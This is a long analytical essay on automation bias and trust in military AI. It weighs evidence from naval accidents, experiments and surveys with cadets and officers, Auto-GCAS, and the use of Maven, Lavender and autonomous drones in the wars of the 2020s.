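On 21 August 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned suddenly to port near Singapore and hit an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled each propeller's thrust. The controls were on touch screens, so sailors could not feel the throttles' position as they could with physical ones.

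This accident fits all three theories. The system was needlessly complex, since it let the crew transfer control of each propeller separately, and the ship was in one of the world's busiest waterways. The crew had too little training on the system, and federal investigators found that the sailors on the bridge were "acutely fatigued". But the investigators also concluded that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

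Ding has good evidence that the design problem was avoidable. The Navy had not consulted its specialists in designing equipment for people, and the touch screens went against their principles. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It then decided to add physical throttles.

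Ding is less convincing when he uses the captain's behaviour against the high-reliability theory. The captain had got used to backup mode, which removed some built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. Ding points out that supporters of the theory usually see operators' ability to work around procedures as a strength. But they have experienced operators in mind, and a captain who avoids a function because he doesn't understand it is a poor example.

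#### The Kabul airlift

In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul as the Taliban took over. It planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, whose programmers worked in short cycles and regularly consulted users. The operation involved 2,627 flights over 17 days, or about 155 a day, many more than the software's designers had intended.

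The software began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours the programmers made several repairs, testing them on a separate copy while liaison officers passed on what users needed. Ding argues that this would have been impossible with a product delivered all at once. The Air Force had given Lockheed Martin the job of modernising the same kind of software in 2006, but a decade after the requirements were set, that earlier project had still involved users very little.

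The airlift shows that close contact between users and programmers can get a failing system working again quickly. It is weaker evidence about accidents because, as Ding says, it was a single mission and the likely harm was limited. A planning mistake might have sent an aircraft off without a refuelling tanker and forced it to land somewhere that would not take the passengers. Ding also cautions that such a flexible approach may not suit nuclear command. Supporters of the high-reliability theory could claim the success too, since they recommend listening to the people closest to the work.

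#### Do the cases separate the theories?

They do so only partly. Ding chose accidents that other scholars had already explained by complexity or poor training, so they are a fairly demanding test of his own theory. He then looked for evidence that only his theory would predict.

The best example concerns Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He remembers screaming at his boss about it, but he lost the argument, and the *Vincennes* crew later lacked that indicator. The problem was therefore foreseeable, and training could not have supplied the missing indicator. However, we have only Jaffe's recollection, which he gave after events had proved him right.

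Ding also uses a report by Congress's auditors, which found that Aegis crews in tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. Hindsight is less likely to have affected this report, because the auditors did their interviews before the shootdown.

His account also helps correct official inquiries, which officers usually conduct and which tend to avoid discussing the people who bought the equipment. By his count, the *Vincennes* report refers to its captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

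The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Ding compares three systems developed by the waterfall method, which all had accidents, with one developed in short cycles, which had none. He includes no waterfall system that worked safely and no short-cycle system that failed. He also says that the American military typically used the waterfall method, so most of its safe systems must have been developed that way too. If nearly every ship has software developed in the same way, the method cannot explain why only one ship had an accident, but the training, fatigue and stress of its crew might.

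The theories are therefore better treated as explaining different things. Poor development can leave the same weakness in every copy of a system, while the crew and the circumstances affect which copy fails first. Ding partly accepts this, since he argues that bad procurement can create the complexity and training problems that the other theories describe. His evidence supports consulting operators earlier, but does not show how many accidents that would prevent. All his cases are American, because he needed interviews and archives that were easier to get in the United States.

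### The missing record of safe operation

Most of these comparisons, like the official investigations, start from something that went wrong. The services have not published how often systems worked without trouble, either in automatic mode or with human approval.

The accidents alone are too few to compare the two services. The best-known mistaken shootdowns are two by Aegis ships, in 1988 and 2024, and two by Patriot batteries, both in 2003. If mistakes occur independently and at a steady rate, a count of two is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an expected number anywhere between about 0.24 and 7.2. One system could therefore be many times as dangerous as the other and still have the same count. The real uncertainty is larger because the two Patriot shootdowns came ten days apart and involved the same software.

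A long run without accidents would also leave a system's error rate uncertain. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the highest error rate that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level is about 3 ÷ n. Even if Patriot had hit no friendly aircraft in the 41,000 or so coalition sorties of 2003, the Army could only have concluded that its error rate was probably below one in 13,700. Its actual rate was one in 20,500, so an equally dangerous system could plausibly have gone through the war without hitting any friendly aircraft.

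The services could improve on this by recording which mode each system was in, what it recommended, and what the crew did. Peacetime records would be the easiest to collect and would be most useful for measuring false alarms. They would provide little evidence of how many real attackers a human crew would miss, and the risk of missing them is the main argument for automatic fire.

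## Surveys and experiments with soldiers and officers

Nobody outside the services can count how often crews checked a machine's advice and how often they accepted it without checking. Researchers can count both in an experiment, because they know the right answer and choose which advice to give. They can also ask officers which machines they would trust. These studies are limited because nobody dies if a participant answers wrongly, and most participants have never operated the weapons being studied.

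### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment tested ordinary adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 people, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Each person went through the same steps:

1. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
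2. They then judged ten more pictures, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The pictures obscured part of the aircraft, and the last five were harder than the first five.
3. After each answer, a "team member" gave an opinion. This was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the participant read that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the opinion was correct.
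4. The participant kept the first answer or changed it. In about one round in nine no advice arrived, and the first answer stood.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They followed advice most often when it came from a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI, perhaps because they expected a half-trained program to do better than a half-trained person.

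Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining quiz answers, practical experience and general familiarity. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as distrust among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know more.

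The curve is fairly shallow, and switching is not always a mistake. About half the advice was correct, so people who seldom switch may be judging it well or may just be stubborn. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased, which suggests better judgement. But few participants scored near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

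The two researchers argued that the public could reasonably stand in for soldiers, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Their own follow-up suggests that there was reason to expect a difference.

### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main test used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could not always check the advice against the picture in the harder ones.

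| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, counting only rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong about half the time, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. The last row comes from a statistical model of 870 such rounds, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

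The adjusted rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often an officer will follow the computer's advice when it is wrong. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because it is based on about 20 mistakes, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues call these rejections algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But correct advice came in only about half the rounds, roughly 796 for civilians and 258 for cadets, so both groups would have rejected it about nine times in ten.

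The more likely explanation is that the count includes people who already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed with them and kept it. If both groups started with the right answer as often as they had in practice, such cases account for about 199 of the cadets' 229 supposed rejections, but only about 414 of the civilians' 718. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds were easier than the test, but they suggest that civilians turned down useful corrections more often than cadets, even though the two groups' measured rates were nearly equal. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people distrust machines more often than they overtrust them.

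The study is better evidence that cadets and civilians differ, though it does not show why. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a supposedly extensively trained adviser, so some of the civilians' errors were sensible decisions based on false information. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for everything else that distinguishes a West Point cadet. The academy both selects and trains its students. Testing the same cadets on arrival and at graduation would help to separate the effects of selection and training.

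The samples differ in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022. The cadets took it in 2025, when people had much more experience with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft by its wings does not require knowledge of technology. That is true, but experience with chatbots could still make people more likely to doubt an AI. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529 and offered a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and the 236 who completed the survey may have been more conscientious than the rest.

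The task was also much simpler than air defence. Each participant looked at a still picture, alone, with no missile apparently on its way. The researchers analysed only rounds in which the adviser gave an opinion, so they could not test errors of omission.

### What officers said they would trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, asked more senior people about a wider range of machines. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the services send many of their future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes the survey as a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an imaginary system at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. The survey varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how far it acted alone, and how many civilians died.

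Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is neutral.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Trust averaged 0.47 with the highest number of deaths, 0.31 lower than with the lowest. It averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It also averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much.

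These results are consistent with fear of error and, to some extent, concern about responsibility. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent precision from a strike system "without a human to hold accountable", which suggests that enough accuracy might make up for the lack of an accountable human. The results do not support the idea that rivalry makes officers trust AI, because their ratings were much the same whether the other country using the technology was China, Russia or an American ally. However, every scenario already involved a war with a powerful enemy, and rivalry could still lead governments to buy systems that their officers do not especially trust.

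Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, but on his scale they leaned towards trust. Even fully autonomous systems and the least precise systems scored above neutral. The officers were selective about AI, but their ratings don't show that they generally opposed it.

It is also unclear what kind of decision the officers had in mind. The journal article is about strategic decision-making, but the survey's scenario described a new military technology used by Army forces. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko described the same survey as a study of soldiers working with machines on the battlefield, which matches the scenario better. He also called the officers a convenience sample that did not represent the American military as a whole.

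In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a higher rate of misidentified targets, especially when the system contributed a lot to the mission. In terms of the earlier inequality, they would accept more false shots in return for fewer misses.

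Lushenko and Robert Sparrow examined cadets' views further in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use and oversight. That is compatible with the West Point experiment, because a cadet can be more enthusiastic about AI than a colonel and still be harder to mislead than a civilian of the same age.

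### The troops who direct air strikes

Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who later wrote *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, surveyed about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers. These troops direct air strikes from the ground, and their own lives might depend on the aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider asked them whether they preferred crewed aircraft or drones. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, 63 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot aboard than ten flown remotely.

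Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. According to a passage from their original article, quoted in War on the Rocks, the troops wanted pilots with "skin in the game" because they thought a pilot who shared their danger would try harder.

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, blame unfamiliarity instead. Howard, who had directed both drones and crewed aircraft in Iraq, and Askonas point out that few controllers outside special operations could have worked much with armed drones before about 2010. They also found only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of an American drone hitting American troops, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft flew many more missions, so these counts do not show which kind was safer, but they give no reason to think drones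 were worse.

The survey data do not settle whether experience with drones would change the controllers' minds. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) replied that controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not prefer them significantly more than those who had not. Controllers who had more contact with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). These results are weak evidence against the idea that familiarity makes controllers prefer drones, because most of them had little experience with drones. On average, only a fifth of the strikes they had directed involved drones. Macdonald and Schneider also recruited participants through other participants, so the sample may not represent controllers in general.

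The troops who distrusted these drones distrusted a remote crew as much as a machine, so the survey is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted a computer's choice of target.

### A computer that takes the controls

F-16 pilots had to accept a computer that takes control of the aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, acts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a tight turn. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which unconscious pilots couldn't respond to and other pilots learned to ignore when there were too many false alarms.

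The designers ranked avoiding collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the designers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. This gave the designers a short period for the computer to act, between the moment a pilot would normally have pulled up and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. If the computer waited until then, pilots would seldom think it had interfered unnecessarily.

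Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed 15 test pilots and interviewed them for between 20 minutes and an hour. The lack of false alarms contributed most to the pilots' trust in the collision avoidance system. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests, and because two arrows on the display moved together as the system got closer to acting, so it did not surprise them. They already knew the recovery maneuver from training.

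These were experienced test pilots who knew the system well, and the study had no comparison group. But later evidence from ordinary units points the same way. The Air Force began fielding Auto-GCAS in September 2014. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, and found that pilots generally received the system well. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* quotes Joseph Lyons, who led the test-pilot study, as saying that pilots did not like the idea at first. By the time of that article, the system had saved four pilots' lives.

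Pilots' resistance therefore seems to have faded as the system proved reliable, as fear of error predicts. More of it should have lasted if professional identity had been the main obstacle. But Auto-GCAS is an easy system for pilots to accept. It takes over for a few seconds, only after the pilot has failed to act, and it doesn't replace any skill that pilots are proud of. The pilot also bears the consequences of both kinds of mistake, whereas someone who lets a missile battery fire automatically puts other people at risk. Pilots could also switch Auto-GCAS off, so accepting it did not commit them to it.

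Distrust probably contributed less to the system's slow adoption than some safety specialists suggest. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of safety slides, uses the long delay as an example of distrust leading to deaths. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, engineers had a working version in the 1980s, but data storage was not good enough to put it on operational aircraft. Pilots may have disliked the idea throughout, but the storage limit was a separate obstacle. The prospect of saving money by losing fewer aircraft eventually convinced the Pentagon.

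The slides' other example is a Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in fog at night in March 2015, killing 11 people. Its disoriented crew had set up an automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late. The crew may have distrusted the automatic hover, but they may also have been too frightened and confused to think of it in time.

### Attitudes and orders

These results are hard to reconcile with the Patriot shootdowns. Officers wanted a person to share control, and the cadets rejected more than 90% of the AI's wrong suggestions. Yet the Army ran Patriot largely in automatic mode, and the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false label even though they had about a minute to question it.

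Part of the explanation is that only some mistakes lead to an investigation. Suppose a system gives wrong advice 100 times to crews who behave like the cadets. They would reject it about 92 times without anyone opening an inquiry, and investigators would find automation bias in each of the eight or so cases where crews followed it. Accident records could therefore contain many cases of overtrust even if crews were sceptical most of the time.

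The same record contains little sign of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues again cite the *Vincennes*, but that example depends on the mistaken claim about Aegis. Without that claim, none of the shootdowns covered earlier is a clear case of a crew rejecting a correct identification by the computer.

Selection cannot explain why the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode. The Army had made that mode the default, so a crew did not need to be unusually trusting to use it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that established practice contributed to the 2003 losses. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the excess trust results from a decision by senior commanders, not from the operator's own bias.

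Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers could approve AI weapons they did not trust. Personal dislike also mattered little in 1962, when the Navy gave its new computers to frigate captains who disliked them.

The West Point experiment offers some indirect evidence that instructions matter. Neither trust in AI nor knowledge of it significantly predicted which cadets followed wrong advice. But cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). These figures combine human and AI advisers.

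The cadets believed an official assurance about a system they could not test themselves, much as Patriot crews believed what the Army had taught them about the computer's labels. In this experiment, the supposedly well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that they base their trust on good reasons, which in real life it often would be.

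Personal attitudes still have some effect. In the nine-country survey, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice. Attitudes probably matter most among those who decide whether a system is built or how it is set. The captain of the *Stark* said he kept his Phalanx gun in manual because he feared it would shoot at harmless aircraft, and Marshal Akhromeyev apparently stopped the Soviet Union from building an automatic nuclear trigger. War-college officers' opinions are therefore worth studying even if they do not predict what a Patriot operator will do, because some of those officers will write the operator's orders.

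None of these studies varied an order or a default setting, so they did not directly test whether orders, training and defaults matter more than attitudes. Researchers could give similar crews the same air-defence simulator and the same faulty recommendations. Half the crews would have to approve each shot before the system fired, and the other half would have to step in to stop it. In each half, instructors could tell some crews that the system was reliable and others that it had misidentified friendly aircraft. If attitudes matter less, changing orders, training and defaults should alter the number of false shots more than replacing trusting operators with sceptical ones.

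## The record of AI in the wars of the 2020s

In the wars of the 2020s, officers have worked from lists of hundreds of targets that software helped to compile, whereas the cadets at West Point judged one aircraft at a time. Some drone pilots have also let a small computer fly the last part of an attack. Most of this software is decision support, which makes proposals for a person to accept or reject, but how the work is divided between person and software varies by system.

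| System | What the software does | What people still do | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Finds objects in imagery, proposes and ranks targets, suggests weapons | Choose targets and order strikes | Tempo and manpower |
| Gospel (Israel) | Proposes buildings to strike | Review proposals and approve strikes | Too few targets for the air force |
| Lavender (Israel) | Rates people as likely members of armed groups | Set the cut-off and review names, how carefully is disputed | Numbers of targets |
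| Drones with automatic final attack (Ukraine, Russia) | Keep hold of a chosen target and fly into it | Find and choose the target | Jamming and losses |
| Drones that search alone (Ukraine, Russia) | By some accounts, find and choose the target too | Choose the area | Jamming |

Only the drones in the last row would choose targets without any human input, and the evidence about them is the most limited.

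### Maven and the staff of twenty

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, combines image recognition with data from many other sources. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and technology companies turned the system into a working tool.

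Choosing a target for an air campaign requires several specialists working in sequence. According to Defense One (2026), in the later stages a "weaponeer" matches each target with an available munition and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Planners then turn the database of targets into a war plan, which other staff use to write orders for the flying units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

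The best-known figure about Maven is that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* adds that many people regarded the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison is still loose. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The cell's 2,000 people included support staff, and it is unclear how many analysts, engineers and contractors elsewhere the corps's 20 depended on. The comparison also covers how much work each team could do, but not how many wrong targets each chose. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the hundredfold difference is in staff size.

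According to Army Times, the aim was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person taking them in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee before an autonomous weapon attacks. At that rate nobody could look into many of the decisions, though a staff can share them out and many would presumably be minor.

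### Maven over Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

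The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post passage in which unnamed sources said that Maven, running with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This is compatible with Cooper's statement, because an officer can make every final decision and still depend on the computer to rank the targets, much as the weapons coordinator on an early NTDS ship did with 20 raids approaching.

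The numbers show a very fast campaign, but they are weaker evidence of how fast decisions were made than people have assumed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. That is one target every 86 seconds. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, a third of the opening rate.

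One would expect a fall like that if staff had prepared much of the first day's list before the war, though shortages of aircraft or munitions could also explain it. An air force that knows when it will attack can spend months choosing buildings and then hit them all in one night.

The tenfold increase is also hard to reconcile with Cooper's own comparison. He called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If the Americans managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, Maven cannot have multiplied the number of strikes by ten, unless the two comparisons measure different things. Maven may well have multiplied the work each planner could do.

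Central Command was under pressure to act quickly, but it largely set that pace itself, in order to act faster than Iran could respond. A ship's captain under missile attack has no such choice about how long he has. The argument for speed is nearly as strong for mobile missile launchers, which may drive away within minutes, as it is at sea. It is much weaker for an office building, because waiting a day does little harm and a mistaken strike is just as harmful.

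On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had used outdated intelligence about a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring military base.

Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. That could be right, but the reported cause is an old database entry, and planners have bombed the wrong building because of old entries even when no AI was involved. To blame the pace, investigators would have to show that staff skipped or rushed a check they normally made and that the check would have caught the error. No published finding shows this. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites experts who think human oversight is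 becoming a rubber stamp, but they too are judging from the pace of strikes, not from watching anyone approve one.

By early April, the Pentagon had decided, without waiting for such findings, to make Maven a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). This status gives a system a lasting place in the budget.

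### Gospel, Lavender and twenty seconds

Israel used two systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender sorts through data on individuals and rates how likely each is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

Israel used Gospel to address an unusual shortage of targets, as its air force could bomb faster than intelligence officers could find things to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. This reverses the "numbers of targets" explanation, because the army used the system to find more targets rather than to cope with too many.

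The dispute over Lavender is about how closely people checked the names it marked. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine based on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on it after a sample check found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. According to them, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

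The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think the early account of decisions made in seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence human commanders were prepared to accept. They say this in a footnote and don't investigate it fully, because they consider the controversy outside the scope of their paper. Practice may also have differed between units and between months, so each account could be true of some units or periods.

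If the officers' figures were right, a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were wrongly marked. A 20-second check of the target's sex would have caught almost none of these errors, because most would have been men with the wrong name, the wrong phone or a loose connection to the group. Shortage of staff is a poor excuse for so short a check. At ten minutes a name, ten analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed the whole list in about 11 weeks. That is slow for an army at war, but it could have assigned more analysts.

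If Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility moves up to the commanders who decided how sure the system had to be and how many civilian deaths they would accept for each target. Those commanders would have delegated by a rule written in advance, like an Aegis captain's doctrine, whereas Abraham's officers describe delegation by habit. The blame falls on different people in the two accounts, but in both the decision about a particular man was largely made before anyone looked at his name.

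### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine also has software that helps officers find and share targets. Kahn and colleagues name Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield data and offer recommendations. The greater change in who or what controls a weapon has come in small attack drones, because of jamming.

A pilot flies such a drone by watching its video. The radio link tends to fail in the last part of the flight, because the drone drops low behind trees and buildings and comes closer to the enemy's jammers. Automatic final attack, which engineers call terminal guidance, works around this in a few steps:

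1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the screen.
2. The pilot marks it, and the drone's computer stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. The computer looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on.

A person still selects the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a civilian car pulls up beside the tank in that time, or if the computer's lock slips from one vehicle to another, a pilot without a link cannot intervene. A soldier who fires an ordinary guided missile often accepts the same risk.

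Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 study for CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to between one and two. Such estimates come from people who build and use the equipment, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison. Even half that gain would give an obvious reason to adopt the technology to an army that was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, as the British institute RUSI estimated.

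Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot keeps control to the end. It adds weight, limits range and can snag, but large numbers of soldiers accept these drawbacks. They would have little use for the fibre if their main aim were to remove the pilot, so their choice is good evidence that the real motive for autonomy here is loss of communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation reaches the same conclusion, calling this the strongest case for autonomy.

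Reports of drones that choose their own targets are harder to assess. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could use AI to search for and select a target. Saker sells the Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia, so neither source is independent. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried a processor powerful enough to select targets, but not whether a pilot had marked the target before the drone hit it.

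### The F-15Es over Kuwait and the F-16 near Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at 7.03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

Many people took "air defenses" to mean a Patriot battery, which would have made this a repeat of the shootdowns of 2003. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot, and drew a lesson about failing to restrain AI. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported, citing sources who knew of the initial reports, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft.

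Most of the evidence since then suggests that the fighter was responsible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) examined a still unauthenticated video that appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage suggested the small warhead of an air-to-air missile. In June, *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (Naylor, 2026) also attributed the loss to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing current and former Air Force officials.

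In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) called the account of a single fighter uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots said on state television that their own low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis. That is possible, but they had good reason to boast. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause.

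If the fighter account is right, a person was in the loop for every shot. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the missile leaves when the pilot presses the trigger. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three, and his best explanation was that a controller on the ground had convinced the pilot that the jets were hostile. Such a controller might have read a wrong label off a screen, so a computer could have contributed to the misidentification, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) regards the failure to identify the F-15Es as the most important open question.

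People can misidentify a target with very little automation. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for enemy aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces around the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was recovered. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and an American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The other aircraft's type, its weapon and how its crew identified the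 target are not public.

The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term covers a pilot's misjudgement, a wrong label and a software fault, so researchers cannot tell from it who or what chose the target. Until the investigators publish more, neither loss belongs on a list of automation failures.

### What nobody outside has counted

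The public evidence on AI in the current wars, unlike that on the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, consists mostly of official statements, leaks, company claims and captured wreckage. No army has published the most useful figures, which would be how often officers rejected proposals from Maven or Lavender and how often they were right to do so.

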